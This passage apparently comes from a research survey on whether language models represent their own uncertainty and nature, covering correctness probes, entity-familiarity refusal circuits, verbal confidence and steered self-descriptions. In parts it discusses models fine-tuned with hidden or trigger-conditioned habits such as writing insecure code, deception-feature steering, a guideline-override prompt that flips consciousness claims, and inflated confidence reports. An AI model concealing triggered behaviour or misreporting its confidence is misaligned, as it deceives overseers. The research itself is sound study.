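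Kirin probed the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning on logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. But on 1,164 further puzzles, those probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. Adding the activations raised the score by about 0.05, but this gain is too uncertain to count as established.

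### How much the question gives away

Input-only baselines, such as the topic classifier in the invented example, measure how well a predictor can do without the model's activations. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built one from a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. From the question alone, it predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six question sets. Seo and colleagues found several shortcuts that could explain this. For instance, a model may be better at science than history, and a guess is more likely to be right when a question offers two options.

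The encoder did best on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, where it scored 0.826 and a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.888. Seo and colleagues then split the questions so that no subject area appeared in both training and testing. The encoder's score fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. The shortcut had inflated the probe's score, but removing it widened the probe's lead from 0.06 to 0.13. On the same split, Llama's output probabilities scored 0.731, slightly better than the probe, when Llama was prompted to answer in one word.

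Seo and colleagues treat the probe's lead over a very small encoder as a measure of self-awareness. That seems too generous, because the lead also reflects any useful fact about the question that the encoder misses, such as how obscure a name is.

A harder test is whether a model's own activations predict its success better than the activations of other models reading the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and later added the larger Qwen 3 32B. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. This agrees with *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), in which a predictor trained on the successes and failures of many models was no worse at predicting other models' success than its own.

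But the two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on Llama's activations could predict Qwen's success by predicting Llama's. Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at the questions that only one model answered correctly. On two factual datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a model's own activations now gave AUROCs 0.015 to 0.034 higher than the best alternative, averaged over layers. In mathematics they gave no advantage.

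Choosing these questions may itself handicap the outside probe. To the extent that it predicts the other model's success, it must be wrong whenever the two models' results differ. But this handicap should also affect mathematics, where no advantage appeared, so it is probably not the whole explanation. For factual questions, a small part of the signal seems specific to the model.

### Random labels, probe capacity and transfer

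Hewitt and Liang proposed the check with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which concerned grammar. They gave each word a random but fixed label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the random one is its selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

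Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property being probed. This interpretation is too strong when the property is correctness. Random labels are unrelated to both the question's topic and the model's internal state, so a probe that recognised only topics would also have high selectivity. Also, if no question appears in both training and testing, a probe trained on random labels has nothing useful to memorise and should do no better than chance.

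The control is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes relied on an activation's position in the text, because success rates varied by position. It shuffled labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but made individual outcomes random. On average, probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on shuffled labels, by 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position was not their only source of information. Researchers could test for reliance on topic by shuffling labels within each topic.

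More powerful probes do not always predict success better. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which used 600 training examples per subject, small neural networks had substantially higher calibration error than logistic regression. Ashuach and colleagues repeated their comparison with neural network probes, and their conclusions did not change.

Transfer to new subjects is a stricter test, and results vary widely. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a probe for Qwen 3 8B trained on 256 biographical examples scored 0.78 on biographies but averaged 0.62 on other material, such as artworks and cities. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Llama's probes kept 81% of their lead over the base rate on new question sets, while Gemma's and Qwen's fell below the base rate on average.

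Training data explains some of this variation. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the average for Qwen2 7B from 0.660 to 0.905. Each dataset contained a usable signal, but in a different direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues likewise found that the directions from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some of their probes had learned cues specific to one dataset.

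A probe can transfer well between subjects and still rely on a shortcut, because some cues are useful in many subjects. Familiar names, for example, could make a correct answer more likely in both geography and sport. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced questions to their names and nouns, much of the predictive power on factual questions remained.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the signal. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models chains of arithmetic problems in which an earlier answer was sometimes wrong. Their probes detected the wrong answer with an AUROC above 0.98. But among the chains that contained an error, the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether it would make the final answer wrong. The models evidently carried information about the error whether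 or not they recovered from it. Other experiments have changed what a model says by altering its confidence signals.

A probe's success also does not establish that the signal is about the model. Kirin offers some of the best evidence that question difficulty does not fully explain such success. In 74% of 73 held-out pairs, each containing a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right attempt higher. Difficulty was identical within each pair, so it cannot explain the result. But a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the same 48 tokens of text did about as well, so the probe may have been tracking the quality of the visible reasoning.

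The model-specific signal that Ashuach and colleagues found is harder for an outsider to reproduce, but it need not be a second-order representation. It was absent in early layers and grew stronger in later ones. They consider this consistent with each model retrieving its own stored facts. If so, the probe may only be measuring the strength of an association, as it might for cities and countries. According to Ashuach and colleagues, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a model recalls a wrong fact, its internal states are indistinguishable from those that produce a right answer.

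## Interventions on the signals behind "I don't know" and stated confidence

Names are convenient for experiments that change a signal of uncertainty, because a model may recall a lot about one basketball player and nothing about another, even when the questions differ only in the name.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation at the last token of each name into features, and scored each feature by how selectively it responded:

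score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For features that respond to unknown names, the subtraction is reversed. The researchers chose the features whose lowest score across entity types was highest, which excluded features that worked only for one type, such as films. One chosen feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the other on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

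On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Removing that direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream made it decline much less often. Adding the known-entity direction had a smaller average effect, but it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. Both directions came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, so post-training apparently linked the new behavior of declining to a distinction the base model already represented.

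The unknown-entity feature also affects recall itself. In Gemma, certain attention heads move facts from the name to the end of the prompt. Steering with the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known entities. The feature may therefore help cause recall failures as well as signal them. When Ferrando and colleagues tested explicit self-report by asking "Are you sure you know" a given entity, the unmodified model favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted this preference only slightly.

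### A default refusal that familiarity switches off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its feed-forward blocks with a transcoder of 30 million features, mapped how those features raised or lowered one another on a given prompt, and tested the map by changing features in the original model.

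The model was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it did not recognise the name. Words about sport in the question activated features that favour naming a sport. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activated a group of "can't answer" features, and "unknown name" features, activated by the name, strengthened that group. The "can't answer" features outweighed those favouring a sport, and the reply began "I apologize".

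With Michael Jordan, the same default met an opposing signal. Features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed both "unknown name" and "can't answer", leaving the way clear for "Basketball". In outline, where ⊣ means "suppresses":

assistant conversation → "can't answer" → "I apologize"

familiar name → "known answer" ⊣ "can't answer"

The model therefore declines by default, and familiarity turns the refusal off. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

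The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. Suppressing them strongly enough increased "can't answer" activity until the model declined. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model declined without any intervention. In the Karpathy case, the features tracked recognition of the name rather than knowledge of the answer, so the label "known answer" overstates what they represent.

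Some interventions did not have the effects expected from the diagram. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the other interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' natural activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

### Does the model use these features at their natural strength?

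Very strong steering is weaker evidence because it could trigger processing that never occurs in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the result on 400 new questions, where steering raised the abstention rate from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-entity feature, at the last token of the name, to a value near the top of its natural range, and abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). A value far beyond the natural range raised it by 12 points.

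Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities and exchanged the signal between them. "Installation" copies the signal's value from the unknown entity's question into the known entity's, and "removal" does the reverse. The table gives the share of the normal difference in behaviour that each exchange accounted for. It covers the published features, directions that Che and Li computed by subtracting average activations, and a set of grammatical features included as an example of a strong result.

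| Signal | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Features for singular and plural verbs, Pythia 70M | 95% | 95% |

None of the four results for the published features was clearly different from zero. In a test with alternative names, Gemma answered more accurately when questions used a common name such as "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of the rare "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity feature changed it by −0.2 points.

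This is a serious correction to the claim that a single feature controls whether the model declines, but it does not show that familiarity is irrelevant. The broader directions had substantial effects, although these were opposite in the two models. Che and Li also edited only one token position at one layer, and later components may compensate for that. In their control experiment, setting a direction for refusing instructions to zero at one place lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and position lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues' edit to the weights was similarly broad, so their evidence that the unknown-entity direction matters may be more reliable than their steering result.

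Other work also finds that detecting an unknown entity is separate from acting on it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a linear direction perfectly distinguished real from invented entities from layer 5 onwards, yet steering along it made fabrication worse. A different direction controlled refusal but detected invented entities poorly. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to a Polish model and found that steering could suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

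Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at how the competing signals add up. They measured the model's preference just before its first word:

Δ = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins an abstention

Ten models from five families favoured answering (Δ ≥ 0) on an average of 27% of unanswerable questions. Components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers. Even when a model went on to abstain, the running total favoured an answer until about 80% of the way through the network. The later push to abstain was often too weak to outweigh this. These results seem to conflict with a default refusal, but Nguyen and colleagues studied other models and questions, including questions about passages that lacked the answer.

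Nguyen and colleagues then amplified the components that favour abstaining by up to three times. The rate of wrongful answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the rate of wrongful abstentions rose by almost as much, from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplification therefore made the models abstain more often but left them little better at judging when to abstain.

### Neurons that flatten the output distribution

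A model can also become less certain without declining to answer, by spreading probability over more tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how some neurons in the final layer do this. These "entropy neurons" add large vectors to the residual stream, but the vectors have almost no direct effect on any token's score.

The explanation lies in two details of the final step. Before the unembedding matrix W converts the stream r into scores, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides r by a measure of its spread, s(r). Ignoring some minor terms, the scores are

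z = W r / s(r)

W also has a few directions to which it barely responds, about a dozen out of 768 in the small GPT-2 model. If u is such a direction, then W u ≈ 0. A neuron that adds a multiple a of u to the stream leaves W r almost unchanged but makes the spread larger:

z′ ≈ z · s(r) / s(r + a u)

Every score shrinks by the same factor, as it would at a higher temperature, so the ranking stays the same. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If the spread doubles, the scores halve to 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%.

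To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the effect on prediction error, first with the divisor s free to vary and then with it held constant. Holding s constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it in some cases, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also identified neurons that move the output towards or away from the overall frequency of words in the training text, which is a reasonable fallback when a prediction is uncertain.

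One entropy neuron in GPT-2 lowers the model's confidence when text repeats. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice, the model can predict the second copy with great confidence. Stolfo and colleagues kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first copy, and the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling attention heads that find the earlier copy reduced the neuron's activation. The neuron therefore protects the model from confident errors, but in this case it responds to a feature of the text, its repetition.

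These neurons also can't easily inform a model's self-report, because they are in the last layer, whose output is used only to choose the next token.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model works out its confidence on request or stores it when the answer is complete. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence rating. The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model produced the rating. The activation at the line break cannot reflect the request, which comes later. If that activation controls the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before it processed the request.

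Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector from high- and low-confidence trials. Adding it at the line break moved the model's confidence rating up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the token just after the line break had no effect, which suggests that the result depends on where the vector is added and not just on the size of the disturbance.

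In a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with average vectors, and confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring only the activation at the line break recovered part of the original confidence. When they swapped line-break activations between trials, an activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between trials of equal confidence had much less effect, so the activation carries more than the content of an answer. The altered activations stayed within the normal variation between trials, which makes these results less vulnerable to Che and Li's objection than those from the early steering of entity features.

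Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how information reaches the confidence rating. In a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect appearing in earlier layers. These results support storage at the line break followed by retrieval at the colon, but each block covered only 12 layers at a time and left most ratings unchanged. In a longer prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call storage the dominant pathway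 but not the only one.

### More than token probabilities

The stored signal contains more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Intervening at the position that produces the answer's first token did not change the stated confidence.

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma to check its answers and try again. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its incorrect ones. Token probabilities did not help predict which incorrect answers it would reject, but stated confidence did, and the line-break activation helped more. The activation also weakly predicted whether a revised answer would be right (AUROC 0.614), while the best combination of outward measures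 was at chance. When the researchers corrupted the answer, restoring the line-break activation partly recovered the model's ability to detect errors.

They call this a second-order confidence architecture, a term from decision neuroscience for a system that evaluates a decision with a signal partly independent of the one that produced it. This is a weaker condition than having a second-order representation, since a proofreader can evaluate a sentence independently of its writer without representing anything about how the writer produced it.

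Stated confidence can also fail to match accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the direction that best predicted accuracy in a Qwen model was almost perpendicular to the one that best predicted stated confidence. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along a confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the sign. When the Qwen model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response, the accuracy and confidence directions were partly opposed. Two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated predictions, so these angles are not conclusive, but they are consistent with a network that makes poor use of information about accuracy when it rates its confidence.

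Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for components that inflate the confidence rating. They took wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models had rated highly and replaced each with the right answer. They kept the cases in which confidence fell and looked for the components responsible. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones. Replacing the activations of ten components in Llama with fixed averages cut its calibration error on one question set from 0.570 to 0.018.

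That last figure overstates the method's benefit. A milder intervention left a larger calibration error (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161), which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. This can happen only if the stronger intervention made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Much of the improvement seems to come from lowering the confidence ratings overall rather than giving the model better access to its uncertainty.

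Confidence appears to influence what models do as well as what they say. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering changed how often models abstained, and changes in the distribution of confidence accounted for 67% of the effect. A further 26% came from a change in how readily models abstained at a given level of confidence. Models also adjusted their abstentions when the researchers told them what level of confidence to require.

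### When uncertainty would be about the model itself

Swapping the activation at the line break showed that Gemma's rating depends on it, which a probe could not have shown. Interventions are less helpful for determining what a signal is about. A signal of familiarity, for instance, may describe only the name, as in the Karpathy case. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma chat model that helped predict wrong answers. In ordinary text, it responded to a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" and to a patient whose condition police had not disclosed. A general concept of things being unknown could make a model decline to answer without representing any state of the network.

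The signal at the line break can also be read as a first-order signal that the answer fits the question badly. A transformer produces the same activations for the same text, no matter who wrote it, so this signal cannot depend on whether the model produced the answer itself. Gemma could also check answers the researchers supplied, and was better at this when the false answers were less plausible.

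A more revealing experiment would damage the model's recall while leaving the question, the name and the proposed answer unchanged. Researchers could, for instance, weaken the attention heads that fetch facts or add noise to the feed-forward blocks that retrieve them. A signal of fit should then fall for right answers and rise for wrong ones. A signal that represents "my recall is unreliable" should move in the same direction for both, whatever the kind of damage. Copying this second signal at its natural strength into an undamaged run should make the model's ratings less extreme and make it abstain more often, while leaving the recalled facts intact. Removing it from a damaged run should restore confident ratings without improving the answers. None of these studies reports such a result.

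## Interventions on the features behind a model's descriptions of itself

Besides rating their confidence in single answers, models describe themselves more generally, for example as an AI without feelings or as someone who likes risk. Researchers have changed these descriptions by steering along directions in activation space. How to interpret these changes depends on what "I" refers to in the model's output. It could refer to whoever is speaking in the text, the assistant character that post-training creates, or the network and the computation it is running. Only a representation of the network's own computation would be second-order.

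### Who "I" refers to

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tracked the pronoun "I" through the training of small models whose developers have released intermediate versions. Pythia 410M, a base model trained on text from before chatbots were common, spoke as an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst judged all of them accidental. When asked whether it was conscious, it continued as a human character, such as someone discussing meditation.

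OLMo 2 1B's pretraining text included chatbot transcripts, and 29% of its continuations as a base model referred to an AI in the third person. At the end of pretraining, the model wrote as an AI in about 6 continuations for every 100 that described one. After post-training, it did so in 195 for every 100.

The disclaimer "as an AI language model" also comes from post-training. It occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo's pretraining text, and at least 2,400 times per billion in the example dialogues used in post-training. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times out of 25. Most of the trained self-description disappeared when Šekrst left out the formatting that marks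 whose turn it is to speak, so it seems to belong to the assistant character that the formatting triggers. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation, though far larger models may behave more consistently.

Questionnaires give similar evidence. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared 67 base models with their post-trained versions. In 62 cases, the post-trained version claimed more warmth, absorption and sense of meaning. The researchers also tested 41 assistants on statements about distress and loss of control. The quarter least willing to make such claims could still produce them when answering as a typical person, scoring 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 when answering as themselves.

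*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant character to a single direction in activation space. Deliberate prompting can push a model away from the assistant end, and some ordinary conversations also make it drift. A network needs to represent the speaker's character to predict any dialogue, because the next word depends on who is speaking. The model's position on the axis therefore describes a speaker in the text, even when the network is producing that speaker's words.

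### Prompts about focus, and features for deception

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tried to get around the trained denials. Without mentioning consciousness, they prompted a model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was, and had another language model judge whether the reply reported an experience.

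Five of the seven models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, reported an experience in all 50 trials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66%. The control prompts asked for a history of Rome or ideas about consciousness, or contained only the final question. Six models reported an experience in at most 2% of these control trials, but Claude 4 Opus did so in 100% of the trials where it received only the final question.

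Berg and colleagues then steered Llama 3.3 70B with sparse autoencoder features from Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. They chose features whose labels mentioned deception or role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". In each trial, they suppressed or amplified two to four of these features at once and asked the model whether it was conscious. The answer was yes in 96% of trials when the features were suppressed and 16% when they were amplified. If the claims of experience were role-play, amplifying the role-play features should have produced more of them. Berg and colleagues suggest that the denials may be role-play instead.

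The control experiments make it hard to accept that the model's ordinary denials of experience are a performance sustained by the deception features. Under the three control prompts, the model reported no experience even when these features were suppressed. The paper treats this as evidence that the effect depends on self-reference. But if the features sustained the ordinary denials, suppressing the features should have weakened the denials under ordinary prompts too.

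It is also unclear what the features encode. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found that steering with such features in a smaller Llama model was fragile, and that similar features were hard to tell apart. When Berg and colleagues amplified the features, one reply was "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", which suggests that the features may simply push the model towards stories about machines that pretend.

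Berg and colleagues reply that the same features affect honesty more widely. On TruthfulQA, 44% of answers were truthful under suppression and 20% under amplification. This comparison leaves out the unaltered model, so the whole difference may come from amplification making answers less truthful. Berg and colleagues also found that suppression did not release violent or sexual content, which argues against a general loss of safety training. Suppression could still weaken the effect of specific training to deny consciousness.

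The wording of the prompt is another problem. The effect survived five paraphrases, but all five, unlike the control prompts, told the model to avoid abstract or third-person explanation, which is the usual form of a disclaimer. Berg and colleagues also asked the models to describe their current state in five adjectives. The lists were more alike across models after the self-referential prompt (average similarity 0.657, compared with 0.587 to 0.628 for the controls), but four of the five words in one typical list, "Focused, Present, Recursive, Self-referential, Disciplined", echo the prompt.

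The models could also be imitating human writing about meditation and introspection. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do this without representing it as role-play, in which case the role-play features would not reveal the imitation. Šekrst thinks this is what happens. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) tested self-reports with classifiers that estimate from activations whether a model treats a statement as true. Small open models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no sign that the denials were untruthful. But a model might represent "I am not sentient" as true just because training taught it that assistants are not sentient.

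### Is the claim about the model in particular?

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that Berg and colleagues' design lacks. The researchers built a "consciousness vector" from the difference between activations associated with affirming and denying consciousness, and added it to three Llama and Gemma models. They also removed the direction that makes such models refuse harmful requests. The models then rated the extent to which various things have minds, from 0 to 10.

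| What the model rated | Unaltered | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Technological objects | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

The models' ratings of themselves never differed significantly from their ratings of chatbots. Belief in God and the supernatural also rose under both interventions. The vector therefore seems to control a general tendency to attribute minds, including to the assistant character. Šekrst adds that a vector built from affirmations and denials can show that a claim depends on the representation that leads to it, but not that the claim depends on the state it describes.

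*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) instead compared a model's words with its activations. In 50 runs in which Llama 70B examined its own processing, it used words such as "loop" and "recursive" more often when its activations at successive tokens were more alike (correlation 0.44). In 25 runs in which it described things like roller coasters and knitting, the correlation was 0.05. The difference between the two correlations would be better evidence of access to the running computation, but with so few runs it is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10). Use of the word "pull", which was part of the method, also correlated with the similarity of activations (0.40).

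### One direction for a habit and its description

A model's description of itself is easier to check when experimenters have created the trait it describes. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code. The models could then describe the habit, even though none of the examples had described it.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that has this effect. They left a model's weights W fixed and trained a low-rank adapter, a small addition to a weight matrix. In the simplest case (rank 1), the adapter consists of two vectors, a and b, and a constant α. For an input x, the output becomes

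h = W x + α (a · x) b

The adapter can add only a multiple of b. Bozoukov and colleagues attached it to the last matrix of one feed-forward block, which writes to the residual stream, so b works as a steering vector whose strength varies with the input. They then replaced the adapter with a fixed steering vector, which they either extracted from the adapter's effects or trained directly on examples of the habit.

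The models answered test questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" A model that had learned to make the other player in a word game say a secret word had to identify that word. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the learned behavior.

| Habit | Adapters throughout the model | One rank-1 adapter | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky gambles, Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
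| Insecure code, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Secret word "ring", Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Secret word "spring", Gemma 2 27B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A single vector can produce both the habit and its description without any inspection of the self. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector v that carries the concept of risk. For a small change, the score of a possible next token t in context c shifts by about

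Δz_t(c) ≈ g_t(c) · v

where g_t(c) measures how strongly that score responds to the residual stream in that context. When the model chooses between lotteries, v raises the score of the gamble. When a user asks "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", v raises the score of "risk". Both effects rely on ordinary knowledge about which options are risky. The network never has to look at its choices, or at v, to answer the question about itself.

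This is causal bypassing if the internal state is the tendency to gamble, because v then causes both the tendency and the description, which is the arrangement Morris and Plunkett warn about. It is not if the internal state is v itself, because the description depends on v, and removing v would remove both the description and the tendency. Neither case requires a second-order representation.

This account also fits cases where models fail to describe their own habits. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning often acts like a constant steering vector, but that models know less about a trained habit when it appears only after a trigger in the prompt. A constant vector affects every question, including questions about the model, whereas a vector that only the trigger activates would be absent when a user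 asks about the habit without including the trigger.

Bozoukov and colleagues found no common direction for self-knowledge. The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and using one in place of the other produced correct self-descriptions only 10 to 22% of the time. They suggest that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas". That is plausible, but the same result would be expected if each vector represented only the habit itself. A useful control would be to ask the steered model about someone else's taste for risk. If that answer changed too, the vector would not be specific to the assistant or to the network.

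Changing how a model describes itself can also change its preferences. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to say that it is conscious, and it acquired preferences that were not in the training examples. This fits the suggestion in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* that a single description of the assistant can shape both its self-reports and its choices.

### Recognising its own writing

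Recognising its own writing might require a model to represent something more specific about itself than its character. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) gave Llama 3 8B one text at a time, written by the model or by a person, and asked whether it was the author. The chat version was right 57 to 66% of the time on three sets of texts and near chance on a fourth. The base model was at chance on all four. In another test, the chat model had to choose which of two texts it had written. When the researchers trimmed the texts to equal length, it could still distinguish its writing from a person's, but could barely, if at all, distinguish it from that of other AI assistants.

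Ackerman and Panickssery subtracted the model's average activations on human texts from its average activations on its own texts, then removed the parts associated with simple answers such as "Yes" or "I". Adding this vector around layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim to have written every test text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. Given a news report about election lawsuits, the model with the vector added replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Removing the vector from the residual stream reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, without affecting answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. The network therefore uses this direction in normal operation.

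They also tried adding the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not at the position of the answer. This too made the model more likely to say it had written the text, so the vector affects how the model processes a text as well as what it answers.

Cheerful, conversational texts activated the vector most, while activations on unpleasant or highly technical texts pointed the other way. The base model's activations also aligned more with the vector on the chat model's texts, but this alignment was unrelated to the base model's answers. Post-training seems to have connected an existing sensitivity to style with the concept of "me". The vector is therefore tied to both the first person and the assistant's writing style, and it does not require any memory of having written the text.

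Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found an effect more specific to each network. They had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts and measured the entropy of the models' next-token predictions. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own text. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show it.

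Part of the cause seems to be surprise. If the network gave a token w the probability p(w), then its surprise at that token is S = −log p(w). Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying probability to a fixed text and measured how the entropy changed from H to H′. The relationship was roughly

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The sensitivity a was similar in the base and chat models. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Steering along directions in the activations that track surprise raised or lowered the entropy of the output, while steering along directions that track the entropy itself had little effect.

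Of all the directions in these experiments, the ones for surprise are closest to the running computation, because surprise depends on what this particular network predicted. But they might represent only that a word is unusual in its context, and not that the network made a prediction. The lower entropy could also arise without a representation of authorship, because a model's own text contains few words that surprise it, and even a base model's entropy falls as unsurprising words accumulate. The assistant character also affects entropy, which was lowest when Llama both wrote and read the text as the default assistant.

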